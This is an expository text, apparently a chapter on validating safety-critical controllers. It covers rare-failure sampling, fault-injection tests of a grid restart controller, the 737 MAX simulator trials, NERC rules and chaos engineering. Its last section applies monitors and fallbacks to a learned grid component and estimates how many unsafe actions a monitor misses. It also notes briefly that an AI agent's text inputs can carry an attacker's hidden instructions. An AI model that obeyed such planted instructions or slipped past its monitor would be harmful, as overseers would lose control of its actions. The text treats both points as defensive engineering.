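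In the Stanford lecture slides *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, Arief (2025) warns of the exploding weights and the risk of underestimating the failure rate. One precaution is to draw a tenth of the runs from f itself, which keeps every weight at 10 or below. However, a few hundred plain runs would probably still miss a region with a probability of 0.001. Arief also describes drawing a generous boundary around the known failures to get an upper limit on the rate, but says this limit becomes loose with many variables.

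Engineers can't choose g by inspection when hundreds of lines could fail. Almada and colleagues looked for cases in which a brief, normally harmless short circuit on one line leaves distant equipment overloaded. They used the cross-entropy method, which adjusts g in rounds.

1. They draw 250 combinations of a faulted line and the time for which one of its three phases stays open.
2. They simulate all 250 and keep the 25 with the most accumulated overload.
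3. They shift g towards the lines and durations in those 25.
4. They repeat this 20 times, which takes 5,000 runs, and then estimate the probability from a fresh batch with weights.

They reduced the computation these runs needed by replacing the detailed simulation with a much simpler model. They fitted that model to detailed simulations of faults on 25 lines, tested it on 25 others and then applied it to all 329, so nobody had compared the two models for most of the lines. The weights correct for the choice of scenarios but not for errors in the simpler model.

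### Splitting

Splitting treats a small probability as a product of larger ones, such as 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, and estimates each factor separately. It doesn't require guessing where the failures are. Liu, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events*, applied a version called subset simulation to a small grid with three generators and two wind farms. They estimated how often a six-cycle short circuit would make the generators lose step with one another, given random wind speeds and consumption. They defined the margin as the longest short circuit the grid could survive minus six cycles.

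1. Draw 1,000 sets of conditions at random and calculate the margin for each.
2. Keep the 100 with the smallest margins. The largest margin among them becomes the first threshold, which a random set of conditions meets with a probability of about 0.1.
3. Make small random changes to those 100 to produce 900 more. Reject any change that takes the margin back above the threshold, and accept the others in proportions that preserve the real distribution of conditions.
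4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new 1,000 until the threshold reaches zero.
5. Multiply the factors of 0.1 by the share of the last 1,000 in which the grid was unstable.

This took about 3,700 simulations. Over 100 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.000489, close to the 0.00048 that Liu and colleagues got from 100,000 plain runs. The estimates varied by 33 percent, compared with 69 percent for plain simulation with the same number of runs. Of the 100 plain batches, 22 contained no unstable case and would have given an estimated probability of zero.

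The saving is smaller than in the normal distribution example. Plain simulation would need about 19,000 runs to reach 33 percent, so splitting reduced the work by a factor of five. It also produced hundreds of unstable cases per estimate, from which Liu and colleagues identified low consumption at one location as the main contributor.

In other versions, engineers save the simulator's state when a run reaches a threshold and restart several copies from there. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) distinguishes fixed-level splitting, in which engineers set the thresholds beforehand, from adaptive splitting, in which the runs determine them. Restarting copies helps only if the rest of the run includes some randomness. Otherwise, every copy ends the same way.

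All versions need a measure of how close a run is to failure, and a poor one can lead the search away from the failures. Lowest frequency can be a poor measure for the invented controller, although it seems a natural one. If the failure is that the controller and the backup relays both disconnect customers, it depends on a coincidence of timing, and a run with a lower frequency is not necessarily closer to it. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (Dengler, Budde and colleagues, 2025) addresses this kind of problem by working backwards from the failure and including the state of the timers in the measure. Its results are preliminary and come from a single reliability example.

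### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. A program controls the disturbances and learns over repeated simulations to cause failures.

1. Engineers define what counts as a failure and how probable each disturbance is.
2. At each step of the simulation, the program chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or another ship's change of course.
3. Each disturbance adds the logarithm of its probability to the program's score, so unlikely disturbances cost more. A failure earns a bonus. A run without one loses points according to how far it was from failing.
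4. Over many runs, the program adjusts its choices to raise the score.
5. The engineers study the failing runs with the highest scores.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose a failure of the invented controller escapes if the link and a breaker are both a little slow, each with an independent probability of 0.1, or if the link is lost completely, with a probability of 0.001. The program loses 4.6 points for the two delays and 6.9 for the lost link, so it learns to choose the delays, which occur together ten times as often.

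*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a ship's collision-avoidance system. The program steers other ships towards the ship being tested. Earlier programs changed a ship's acceleration at short, fixed intervals and could produce manoeuvres that no real crew would attempt. The new program can choose a ship's next waypoint only when the ship nears its current one, and each waypoint must bring the ship closer to its destination.

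A previous version of the waypoint method controlled one ship and found near-collisions but no collisions. The developers suspected that one ship didn't challenge the collision-avoidance system enough. The new program controls several ships. It also remembers earlier observations, because it can observe only part of the simulator's state. Sitorus and colleagues report that it generates realistic scenarios that lead to collisions, and that it remains effective with another version of the collision-avoidance system. The earlier lack of collisions was probably due at least as much to the limits of the search as to the collision-avoidance system.

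Because the program has learned to cause collisions, the share of runs that end in one is not a failure probability. Some collisions are also not the controller's fault. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that many methods create situations that no vehicle could handle, for example by having another car cut in too late for braking to prevent a collision. They also question the assumption that a controller that passes a hard test will pass easier ones. Most of the eight autopilots they tested lacked the consistency that such assumptions require. An operator should therefore not infer from a contained loss of 1,200 megawatts that the controller would also contain a loss of 800.

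### Scenario generation by model checking

Randomly chosen tests can miss a combination of faults. A model checker is a program that systematically explores the possible states of a simplified model, usually to prove that something can't happen. Engineers can also use it to generate tests that cover every combination on a list.

*Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (Bozzano, Fall and colleagues, 2026) does this for an open-source controller that regulates a civil aircraft's altitude, vertical speed and airspeed.

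1. They wrote a simplified model of the aircraft and controller, attached possible faults to the sensors and specified the combinations of faults to cover.
2. The model checker generated an abstract scenario for each combination.
3. Their software translated each scenario into concrete signals, such as a certain level of noise on the airspeed sensor.
4. It ran these signals through the original, more detailed simulation of the aircraft.
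5. Monitors, generated automatically from the written requirements, checked each recording.

The simplified model therefore affects which scenarios they run but not the verdicts.

In the reported tests, the autopilot had to change the aircraft's vertical speed by 2.5 metres per second. It had to settle to within 5 percent of the target in 10 seconds or less, overshoot by no more than 10 percent, and rise from 10 to 90 percent of the change within 6 seconds. The faults were random noise and a slow drift of the sensor reading towards zero. Normal noise means a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 decibels, and each 10-decibel drop in that ratio multiplies the noise variance by ten.

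| Sensor fault | Settles in time and stays there | Overshoot within limit | Rises in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise at 35 decibels | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noise at 25 decibels | No | Yes | Yes |
| Noise at 15 decibels or below, including on the vertical-speed sensor | No | No | Yes |
| Drift of 0.1 percent per second | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drift of 1 percent per second on at least one sensor | No | Yes | No |

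The last column can be misleading. The autopilot passed the rise-time test under heavy noise because the aircraft's vertical speed swung so widely that it crossed the 90 percent mark early. A report that listed only this requirement would make a badly disturbed aircraft look responsive.

Bozzano and colleagues also ran conventional simulations with hand-built checks, and the two methods agreed on every verdict. This is good evidence that the team encoded the requirements consistently, but it doesn't validate the aircraft model, because both methods used the same one.

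They then replaced each sensor with a group of three and added a voter, which normally averages the readings that agree. With one faulty sensor in each group, the autopilot met all the requirements at 25 decibels of noise and at the slower drift. They expect the fault to get past the voter when two or three sensors in a group are faulty, but do not report results for those cases.

The published voting rule also does not define the output when the middle reading is close enough to both of the others but they are too far from each other. It covers only readings that all agree, readings that all disagree, and a single agreeing pair. A drifting sensor could easily produce the undefined case. The software presumably handles it sensibly, but a reviewer would want to see a test.

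The study supports the conditional claim that the autopilot meets its requirements under the tested faults if no more than one sensor per group is faulty. Covering every combination on a list does not show how often each one occurs, so engineers would also need to know how often two sensors fail together to get a failure probability.

### Sampling cascading failures

In a cascading failure, the loss of a few lines overloads others, which disconnect and overload more. Simulating every possible starting point is difficult because there are so many. Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014), in *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, studied a model of the Polish grid with 2,896 lines and transformers, which form about 4.2 million pairs and 4 billion groups of three. Only 540 of the pairs cause a blackout of at least 5 percent of consumption, so testing pairs at random would find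 one about every 7,800 tries on average.

1. Start with a large random set of outages that blacks out the simulated grid.
2. Try smaller random subsets and keep one that still causes a blackout. Continue until restoring any single line would prevent it.
3. Repeat with new random sets and record how often the search finds a combination it has already found.
4. Use that rate to estimate how many dangerous combinations there are in total.
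5. For each one found, multiply the probabilities of the outages by the size of the blackout. Add up the results and scale the sum to allow for the combinations not yet found.

If the search had found 400 of an estimated 500 combinations, for example, the last step would multiply the sum by 1.25. On two test grids, the method was at least 100 times faster than plain simulation, with no measurable bias. Rezaei and colleagues could also see which lines contributed most to the risk. In the Polish model, halving the outage probabilities of three lines would reduce the risk by 33 percent.

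The calculation assumes that the initial outages are independent, so it misses shared causes like the substation battery in the earlier example. If each of two lines is out 1 time in 1,000, and 5 percent of one line's outages come from storms that also take out the other, the probability that both are out is about 50 in a million, instead of the 1 in a million that independence would give. *Risk of Cascading Blackouts Given Correlated Component Outages* (2019) therefore uses the joint probability of the outages. *The most frequent N-k line outages occur in motifs* (2022) uses recurring patterns in utility records of multiple outages to choose which combinations to simulate.

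For the invented claim, the operator would have to count every cascade that crosses the region's border, however small, instead of applying the 5 percent threshold.

### When a search finds nothing

Corso and colleagues write that confidence in a system's safety increases with additional sampling if no failures turn up. How much it should increase depends on how likely the search was to find a failure. Suppose the engineers think there is a 30 percent chance that the invented controller has a serious defect. A clean result lowers that chance to 26 percent if their search would find such a defect only 20 percent of the time, and to 4 percent if it would find one 90 percent of the time.

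The engineers can measure how well the search finds failures by planting some. A colleague makes copies of the controller and puts a known defect into each, such as an outdated list of streets or a timer that lets the relays act as well. The people running the search aren't told what the defects are. If they find 4 of 20, a clean result on the real controller means very little. If they find all 20, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the search finds at least 86 percent of defects like the planted ones. Other defects may be harder to find, because people can only plant those they have thought of.

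A search can also converge on one failure and miss others. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes this as a common drawback of falsification methods. Some of the copies should therefore contain two unrelated defects, one much easier to trigger than the other.

An exhaustive search is better still where one is possible. Rezaei and colleagues ran their search for dangerous pairs three times, and the estimate settled at 540 each time. They then tested all the pairs and found 540 dangerous ones. For groups of three, the estimate was approaching 64,000, but they had no complete count to compare it with.

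Engineers can test importance sampling in the same way. If those who sampled around +3.09 had planted a second failure region below −3.09, their estimate should have doubled to 0.002. It would have stayed at 0.001, showing them that their sampling could miss half the risk.

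## Testing the real controller with injected faults

A search that finds every planted defect in a simulated controller can still miss faults in the wiring, clocks or communications links that the simulation leaves out. To find them, engineers have to test the real equipment while deliberately introducing faults, a method called fault injection.

### From the software to the live system

| Test | What is real | What is simulated | Main cost | What it cannot show |
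| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software alone | The controller's code | Everything else, including the processor | Computing time | Faults in hardware, wiring and timing |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The controller and some of its communications | The grid, its measurements and its breakers | Specialist time to build the model and connect the equipment | Anything the grid model omits or gets wrong |
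| Factory acceptance | The equipment for delivery | Usually the grid and the site's own links | Staff time for maker and buyer | Mistakes in installation |
| Site acceptance | The installed equipment, wiring and links | The disturbance, which crews imitate with false measurements | Crews on site, equipment out of service | The grid's response, if crews block the breakers |
| Staged fault on live equipment | The equipment and part of the grid | Little or nothing | Crews, extra equipment, risk of damage | Severe faults and bad conditions |
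| Drill in service | The whole system, its operators and its customers | Sometimes the cause | Risk to customers | Faults that nobody dares to stage |

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real controller to a simulation of the system it controls. The simulator calculates the frequency and voltage and sends them to the controller as measurements. When the controller sends a command to open a breaker, the simulator opens a simulated one, and the next measurements reflect the change. The simulation has to run in real time because the controller does, so thirty minutes of grid behaviour take thirty minutes to test. At that rate, the 2,995 clean tests calculated earlier would take two months.

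Acceptance tests are defined by their purpose, which is to let the buyer decide whether to take the equipment. A factory acceptance test can itself use hardware in the loop. At the site, crews commonly feed artificial currents and voltages into the controller's terminals and check that the right signal reaches the right breaker. (The commissioning tests that NERC recommends for data centres also belong here.)

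Tests further down the table are more realistic, but the faults that engineers can risk injecting are milder. A British project that took one controller from a test bench to a live network illustrates this.

### A controller for restarting the grid

Distributed ReStart, a project that ended in 2023, explored how local power plants, wind farms and batteries could restart the British grid after a national blackout. An anchor generator starts up and energises the lines around it, and operators then reconnect customers block by block. The network is fragile at first, because a single block may draw 20 megawatts from an area whose largest generator produces 45.

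GE built a prototype controller to balance generation and consumption. It reacts if the frequency changes by more than 0.25 hertz per second for 0.06 seconds, or differs from Britain's normal 50 hertz by more than 0.3 hertz for 0.2 seconds. It then adjusts a battery and a load bank, a set of resistors that absorbs power. A slower function changes the output of the wind farms so that the battery and load bank regain capacity to respond. The controller disconnects customers as a last resort.

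GE Digital's *DRZC Factory Acceptance Testing 1* (2022) describes the first test bench for the distribution restoration zone controller (DRZC). The controller, the operators' control software and the unit that passes the controller's commands to the power plants were all real. The simulator represented the network around Chapelcross in southern Scotland, including its anchor generator, wind farms and customers. GE added a load bank and a battery to the model.

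The pass rule for one test was set beforehand. After a block of customers was connected, the frequency had to stay above 48.6 hertz and could not change faster than 0.8 hertz per second for more than half a second. A 16-megawatt block pulled the frequency down to 48.6 hertz, which GE Digital judged acceptable. Because that figure is rounded to one decimal place, it does not show whether the frequency stayed above the limit. Under the procedure, the engineers had to revise the controller's thresholds and repeat the test if it failed. A pass therefore shows that suitable settings exist for this network, but not how well they would work elsewhere.

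Another test gives stronger evidence because GE repeated it without the protective step. Before a large block of customers is connected, the controller can "prime" the network by raising the wind farms' output and having the load bank absorb the extra power. The load bank stops absorbing it when the customers connect. With priming, connecting a 20-megawatt block lowered the frequency to 48.6 hertz, and the rate of fall exceeded 0.8 hertz per second for 0.35 seconds. Without priming, the frequency fell to 48.1 hertz and exceeded that rate of fall for 1.2 seconds.

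The testers then gave the system too low an estimate of the next block's consumption. The system skipped the priming, and the network exceeded both limits. GE does not expect this in practice because estimates should be cautious, but the result then depends on whoever supplies the estimate.

GE also injected a failure that it expected the controller to handle only partly. Two wind farms supplying about 17 megawatts disconnected at the same time. The frequency fell to 47.9 hertz, the controller disconnected customers, and the network settled after about 50 seconds. When the two losses came ten seconds apart, the frequency stayed at or above 48.9 hertz. The pass rule for this case was that the controller's action should be "helpful but not sufficient". To judge whether it helped, the testers needed to repeat the same losses with the controller switched off, but the report describes no such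 run.

Several features of the bench made the controller's job easier or left part of it out.

- The simulated anchor generator reacted quickly to changes in frequency. GE expects a real one to be slower, which would leave more of the work to the controller.
- Simulated customers used less power when the voltage fell, which softens a disturbance. GE considered this more realistic than constant consumption, but constant consumption had also caused computing problems during simulated blackouts.
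- The simulator received commands over a fast local protocol. Real sites would need a different one, or direct wiring.
- Customers reconnected after a blackout draw extra power for about half an hour. The tests compressed this to a few minutes.
- The bench could not simulate the loss of the line between the anchor generator and the rest of the network, and the controller had no function for dealing with it.

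GE's comments also give no results for two planned cases in which a communications link fails before a disturbance. The report's summary says the tests "were all completed successfully", which is fair only for the tests GE could run. GE recommended a detailed failure modes and effects analysis before anyone used the controller routinely.

### Eleven milliseconds

The National HVDC Centre then tested the controller on a second bench, with a different simulator and a separately developed model of the same network. GE Digital's *DRZC Independent System Testing* (2023) reports that the controller restarted the simulated network much as it had before. The testers also placed a network emulator in the data cables to delay messages by a chosen amount. They switched 10 megawatts of load on and off while they increased the delay.

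Delaying the link that carried the controller's commands by 10 milliseconds in each direction made no noticeable difference. At 11 milliseconds, communication stopped and the controller could no longer act. Engineers traced the problem mainly to the large number of commands it was sending, many of them duplicates. After they removed the duplicates, the link kept working with delays of up to about 150 milliseconds. They could not give an exact limit because the controller sends more commands during a disturbance, which is also when losing the link would be most harmful.

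Delays to the incoming measurements caused a more gradual decline. These are the results for one of the two measurement links.

| Added delay | Lowest frequency after load connects | Highest frequency after load disconnects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.8 Hz | 51.2 Hz |
| 50 ms | 48.9 Hz | 51.2 Hz |
| 60 ms | 48.8 Hz | 52.7 Hz |
| 70 ms | 47.2 Hz | 53.5 Hz |
| 80 ms | 46.5 Hz | 53.5 Hz |
| 90 ms | 46.5 Hz | 53.3 Hz |

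With 60 milliseconds of added delay, the controller still coped when load connected but did much worse when load disconnected, so testing only connection would have missed the problem. At 90 milliseconds, the controller rejected the measurements as too old and did nothing, so the last row shows the network without its fast control. The 80-millisecond row is almost the same, which means the controller was still acting at that delay but with almost no benefit. The measurements were already about 120 milliseconds old before the emulator added any delay.

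Tests on the second simulator exposed these weaknesses because they injected a fault that the first tests had not included. The second simulator also ran a more detailed electromagnetic transient model, but the extra detail did not expose the weaknesses. GE Digital considers such detail irrelevant to testing this controller and recommends a simpler simulation in most cases.

GE also recommends that the vendor's own tests should be enough for later, similar networks. GE makes the controller, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but testing at the centre was also difficult. Neither side could see much of the other's equipment, dealing with faults in the data links required several kinds of specialist, and a poor internet connection forced GE's engineers to travel to the centre for small changes. A buyer might reasonably accept vendor testing if the vendor repeats the delay tests for every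 new network.

In June 2023, the project tested the prototype on real lines at Redhouse in Scotland, with a battery in place of the usual anchor generator. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, planned three phases over two weeks, the first on a third party's network alone. According to Distributed ReStart's *Closedown Report* (2023), the team used isolated networks, special protection settings and additional equipment, and no customers were affected. NESO's *Distributed ReStart* project page lists £500,000 for this follow-on trial, and the budget for the whole project was £11.7 million.

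The trial was evidence that the controller could work with real equipment and wiring. It could not show how large a block of customers the battery could pick up, because the battery coped with the largest load step the team could apply. NESO says the limit had to be calculated instead, so it still depends on a model even though the trial took place on a live network.

### A test for the invented controller

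The delay tests suggest how to examine a failure in which a slow link can lead the invented grid controller and its backup relays to each disconnect 1,200 megawatts of customers. The controller normally finishes disconnecting its customers 0.25 seconds after the loss. Once the frequency falls below 59.3 hertz, the relays take 0.1 seconds to confirm the reading, and the breakers take another 0.1 seconds to open. A hardware-in-the-loop test could go as follows.

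1. The engineers connect version 3.2 of the controller, its real link and one real backup relay to the simulator. They start the simulated grid at 60.00 hertz, with the station supplying 1,200 megawatts and the other generators running at 10,000 megawatts with an inertia constant of 4 seconds.
2. They set a network emulator to delay every message from the station by 0.6 seconds.
3. Ten seconds later, they trip the station.
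4. They record when the station's message leaves, when it arrives, when the controller and the relay each issue a command, how much load the simulated breakers disconnect, the frequency, and the flow on every line to the neighbouring regions. All the recorders use the same clock.
5. The controller passes if the total disconnected is between 1,100 and 1,300 megawatts, the frequency stays above 59.0 hertz, and no line to a neighbour exceeds its rating in the next thirty minutes. The engineers write this down before the first run.
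6. A separate recorder at the controller's end has to show that the message arrived 0.6 seconds later than in a run without the delay. If it did not, the run is void and doesn't count as a pass.

The last step matters because the test result looks equally clean whether the controller handled the fault well or never received it. For example, a tester could easily set an emulator to delay the wrong address.

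The engineers can calculate the likely result beforehand. The frequency falls by 0.9 hertz per second and passes 59.3 hertz after 0.78 seconds. The delayed controller disconnects its customers at 0.85 seconds. Ignoring any help from other generators, this stops the fall at about 59.24 hertz but does not bring the frequency back above 59.3. The relays therefore disconnect their customers too, and the test fails with 2,400 megawatts off the grid.

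To pass, the controller must discard a message that arrives too late. The relays would then act alone at 0.98 seconds, with the frequency at 59.12 hertz. On the windy night described earlier, with an inertia constant of 2 seconds, discarding the message would not be enough, because the frequency would reach 58.94 hertz before the relays' breakers opened, and the neighbouring utilities' relays would already have started to act. The operator should run the test under both conditions and with several delays, since the limit may be as abrupt as the one at 11 milliseconds.

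### The effect without the cause

Where engineers inject a fault also affects what the test shows. In one of the ReStart tests, GE needed an invalid measurement, so the procedure had engineers mark a measurement as invalid inside the controller. This tested how the controller treated measurements already marked as bad, but not whether a failing instrument's measurements would be marked in the first place.

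A similar shortcut had far more serious consequences in the Boeing 737 MAX. Its automatic MCAS function pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

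In September 2019, the NTSB issued a set of recommendations that examined Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS. To test how pilots would respond if MCAS activated when it should not, Boeing had made the stabiliser in a flight simulator move as fast and for as long as MCAS would command. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning and the nose dropping, and feel the control column getting heavier. Boeing told the NTSB that it was studying the pilots' response regardless of what had triggered MCAS.

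The trials therefore did not include a false sensor reading. In the real aircraft, such a reading also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall, and it can trigger alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The crews of both accident flights had to deal with several warnings at once, while the pilots in the simulator trials had to deal only with the stabiliser.

Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, overcome it with the control column, promptly trim away the extra force and, if necessary, follow a memorised procedure. On that basis it rated the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The NTSB found that the accident crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

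The simulator trials supported the narrower claim that pilots could handle the stabiliser's movement when little else was wrong. To test the broader claim, Boeing would have had to feed a false reading into the simulated sensor and let it trigger all the resulting warnings. It would also have needed ordinary crews who did not know what was coming, since people react faster to a failure they expect.

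The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reconsider its assumptions about pilots in light of all the alerts a failure could produce, and change the design, procedures or training where necessary. It asked for the same review of other large aircraft. It also asked for better methods of checking such assumptions during certification, and for cockpit tools to help pilots decide which failure to deal with first.

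The delay test for the invented controller has a milder form of the same weakness. An emulator delays only the messages the engineers select, but a congested network might also delay the breaker reports and the operators' alarms. The engineers could instead congest the real link by flooding it with traffic. That test would be harder to repeat exactly, so they would probably want both.

### What PRC-012-2 requires

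Operators must also keep testing a controller after it enters service. In North America, NERC's standard PRC-012-2 covers remedial action schemes, which detect particular grid conditions and respond automatically, for example by disconnecting generators or customers. The invented controller would probably count as one because it acts on a signal that a particular station has dropped out. Its backup relays would not, because NERC's definition excludes load-shedding schemes made up only of separate relays that respond to low frequency.

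Before putting a new or functionally modified scheme into service, its owner must submit the design to the reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wide area, and resolve any reliability problems the coordinator finds. The other main duties recur at fixed intervals.

| Duty | Interval or deadline |
| --- | --- |
| The coordinator reviews a new or modified scheme | Within four full calendar months, unless the parties agree on another schedule |
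| The planning coordinator re-evaluates each scheme | At least every five full calendar years |
| The owner analyses each operation, and each failure to operate | Within 120 full calendar days, unless the parties agree on another schedule |
| The owner submits a plan to correct a deficiency | Within six full calendar months |
| The owner carries out a functional test | At least every six full calendar years, or twelve for a "limited impact" scheme |

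A limited-impact scheme is one whose failure or unintended operation cannot cause or contribute to serious trouble such as cascading outages or voltage collapse.

For all other schemes, the five-yearly evaluation must consider two kinds of defect. If a single component fails when the scheme should act, the grid must still meet the performance requirements the scheme was meant to satisfy. If a single malfunction makes the scheme act when it should not, the grid must remain stable, without cascading outages, overloaded equipment or unacceptable voltages. For the invented controller, the planner would have to study the effect of disconnecting customers using 1,200 megawatts when no station has failed.

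These evaluations are normally studies with a grid model. The functional test uses the real equipment, but the owner may test the scheme in overlapping segments. A correct operation in service can count as the test for the segments that took part. This is practical, since few owners could trip a power station just to test a scheme. However, a segmented test could easily miss a timing fault. Each part of the invented controller might respond correctly while the delays added up to more than half a second. The standard also doesn't specifically require the owner to test with a slow link.

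The standard also has a gap for software updates. A change to the scheme's logic normally counts as a functional modification and requires a new review, but the standard excludes changes that only correct existing errors. An owner could correct an error in version 3.2 and put the new version into service without another review. A retest would still be sensible because a fix can change other behavior, as when the fix for the ReStart controller's duplicate commands changed how much delay the link could tolerate.

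### Breaking live computer services on purpose

Some internet companies inject faults into services while customers are using them, a practice known as chaos engineering. Netflix popularized it with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen virtual servers during working hours, when engineers are available to respond. If the service is designed properly, other servers take over and viewers notice nothing.

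Netflix later built a system that limits the harm more carefully.

1. Engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as how many people successfully start a video each second.
2. They direct a small share of users to two equal groups of servers.
3. They inject a fault, such as a slow response from another service, into one group and leave the other alone.
4. They compare the two groups. If the affected users have noticeably more trouble, the system stops the experiment automatically.

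The untouched group gives engineers the comparison that the test with the two wind farms lacked. They can also see how the fault affects real users and traffic, which no test bench fully reproduces.

A grid operator cannot copy this approach for a major loss of generation, because every customer on a connected grid shares the same frequency, whereas Netflix can confine a fault to a small share of its viewers. An operator could trip a station while it was producing only 100 megawatts, but the dip in frequency might be too small to trigger the backup relays. The operator would still need a test bench to see how the relays and the controller behave together.

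Limiting a fault to a few users also fails if the fault affects something all users share. Shutting down one of AWS's Enactors would probably have shown that the others could take over, but to reproduce the race that erased DynamoDB's addresses, engineers would have had to slow one down at the wrong moment. On the live service, that could have caused the outage they were trying to prevent. Such a test belongs on a separate copy of the system. So do tests of faults that could destroy data or machinery, because stopping the experiment would not undo the damage.

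Facebook's outage of October 4, 2021, involved a fault that its drills had not covered. The company regularly practised for disasters by taking a service, a data centre or a region offline. During routine maintenance, a command accidentally disconnected the network that links all its data centres. A checking tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. Facebook's services went down for about six hours, and its engineers lost many of the internal tools they normally used for repairs.

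The company said afterwards that it had never run a drill in which the whole network went offline and would look for ways to simulate such an outage. A live drill of that size would have put every user at risk and might have disabled the means of ending it. The smaller drills still helped during the recovery, because engineers had practised bringing large parts of the system back gradually and knew how to avoid a surge in traffic and power use that could have brought the services down again.

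## Evidence for learned controllers and AI agents

A drill covers only the failures that somebody anticipated. With an ordinary controller, engineers can look for others by reading the program. They can't do this with a learned controller, whose behaviour comes from training on data, or with an AI agent, which uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through other software.

Suppose the operator of the example grid adds a learned component to its controller. The component switches water heaters and industrial furnaces on or off about 10,000 times a year, with their owners' agreement, to keep power flows on the lines to neighbouring regions within limits.

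### What training changes

Engineers check an ordinary controller against a specification of what it should do in each situation, but the learned component has only a general aim, such as low flows at low cost. Training adjusts its numerical weights, possibly millions of them, until it does well on recorded days. An engineer could read every weight and still not know what the component will do tomorrow. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that testing alone cannot justify a claim that dangerous failures are very rare, so developers also need a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for learned components at present.

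The component may also receive inputs unlike anything in its training data. If the recordings include no heat wave during which a major line was out for repair, nobody knows what the component will do in one. It will still produce an output, which will look no different from its outputs in familiar conditions.

Language models add further difficulties. A model may respond differently to the same request, so passing a test once does not show that it will pass the same test again. Its input can also be free text, such as an error log or a customer's message, in which an attacker may have hidden instructions.

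Updates are harder to validate for learned controllers than for ordinary software. A fix to ordinary software often changes only a few lines, which engineers can review, but retraining can change every weight, including those behind decisions the old version got right. The operator therefore has to test the retrained component as if it were new, unless the safety argument doesn't depend on how the component behaves.

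### A monitor and a fallback

Engineers can build such an argument around a monitor, a separate check that can block a controller's action or hand control to a fallback, which is a simpler controller or a safe state. In the invented case, the fallback is a fixed schedule that keeps the lines well below their limits, and the monitor is an ordinary program that reads the flows from meters. For a line rated at 1,000 megawatts, the engineers might set up the monitor and fallback as follows.

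1. They state what must not happen, which is a flow above 1,000 megawatts.
2. They work out how much worse things can get before the fallback takes effect. If it needs 20 seconds and the flow can rise by 3 megawatts per second, that is 60 megawatts.
3. They subtract those 60 megawatts and the largest measurement error, say 15 megawatts. The safe region is any flow up to 925 megawatts.
4. Before each action, the monitor predicts the resulting flow. If the flow is 890 megawatts and the component proposes to switch on heaters that add 50, the prediction is 940. The monitor blocks the action and switches to the fallback.
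5. The learned component regains control only after the flow has stayed below 880 megawatts for ten minutes. Otherwise, control might pass back and forth every few seconds.

The fallback could start too late with a limit of 990 megawatts, but with a limit of 700 megawatts the learned component would rarely be in control, and the operator would have little reason to pay for it.

If the engineers have set the limit correctly and the meters, monitor, switch and fallback work, the component can propose anything without overloading the line. The containment claim then depends on those parts, which engineers can specify and test in the usual ways. Retraining the component doesn't affect them.

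Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can check its position, and a conventional guidance system can steer it back. They call such a system "assuredly guarded" because the monitor uses no AI.

A self-driving car is harder to guard. Its monitor needs the positions of other vehicles and pedestrians, and usually gets them from a learned perception system. If that system misses a cyclist, the monitor may approve a path that hits the cyclist. Simple sensors connected to an emergency brake help, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that forward collisions are only one hazard among many, citing a classification that sorts 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories. The main controller also has to account for the emergency brake, and may have to choose a worse manoeuvre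 to avoid triggering it.

Changing the task is sometimes easier. For example, a shuttle bus on its own track doesn't need AI perception. Where the task can't be changed, Bloomfield and Rushby accept that developers need both monitors and better training and testing of the learned parts.

### Counting the unsafe actions that get through

A real monitor will miss some unsafe actions, for example because its figures for the heaters are out of date. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the invented component's decisions would overload a line, and the monitor misses 2 percent of those. The number of missed unsafe actions per year is

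10,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.2

or one every five years on average.

By the formula for failure-free tests, the operator can claim with 95 percent confidence that the monitor misses no more than 2 percent of unsafe proposals if it catches 149 of them without a miss, because 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 0.05. The component makes ten unsafe proposals a year in service, so collecting 149 there would take about 15 years. In simulation, it would take about 149,000 decisions, or 41 hours at one decision per second.

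A monitor doesn't record the unsafe proposals it misses, so engineers need another way to identify them. They could run every decision through a detailed grid model. They could also write 149 unsafe proposals themselves, but these might be easier to catch than the component's own mistakes.

The result is sensitive to two changes. Retraining might make 1 decision in 200 unsafe. Or a faulty meter that the monitor also relies on might cause one in ten of the unsafe proposals. The monitor would then miss all of those and 2 percent of the rest, or 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 11.8 percent of unsafe proposals.

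| Case | Unsafe proposals per year | Share missed | Missed unsafe actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original figures | 10 | 2% | One every 5 years |
| After retraining | 50 | 2% | One a year |
| Shared faulty meter | 10 | 11.8% | One every 10 months |
| Both | 50 | 11.8% | One every 2 months |

Even the 2 percent figure may not hold after retraining, because a new version can make different mistakes. A monitor that blocks every action outside the safe region avoids this problem, but having caught 149 out of 149 is not enough.

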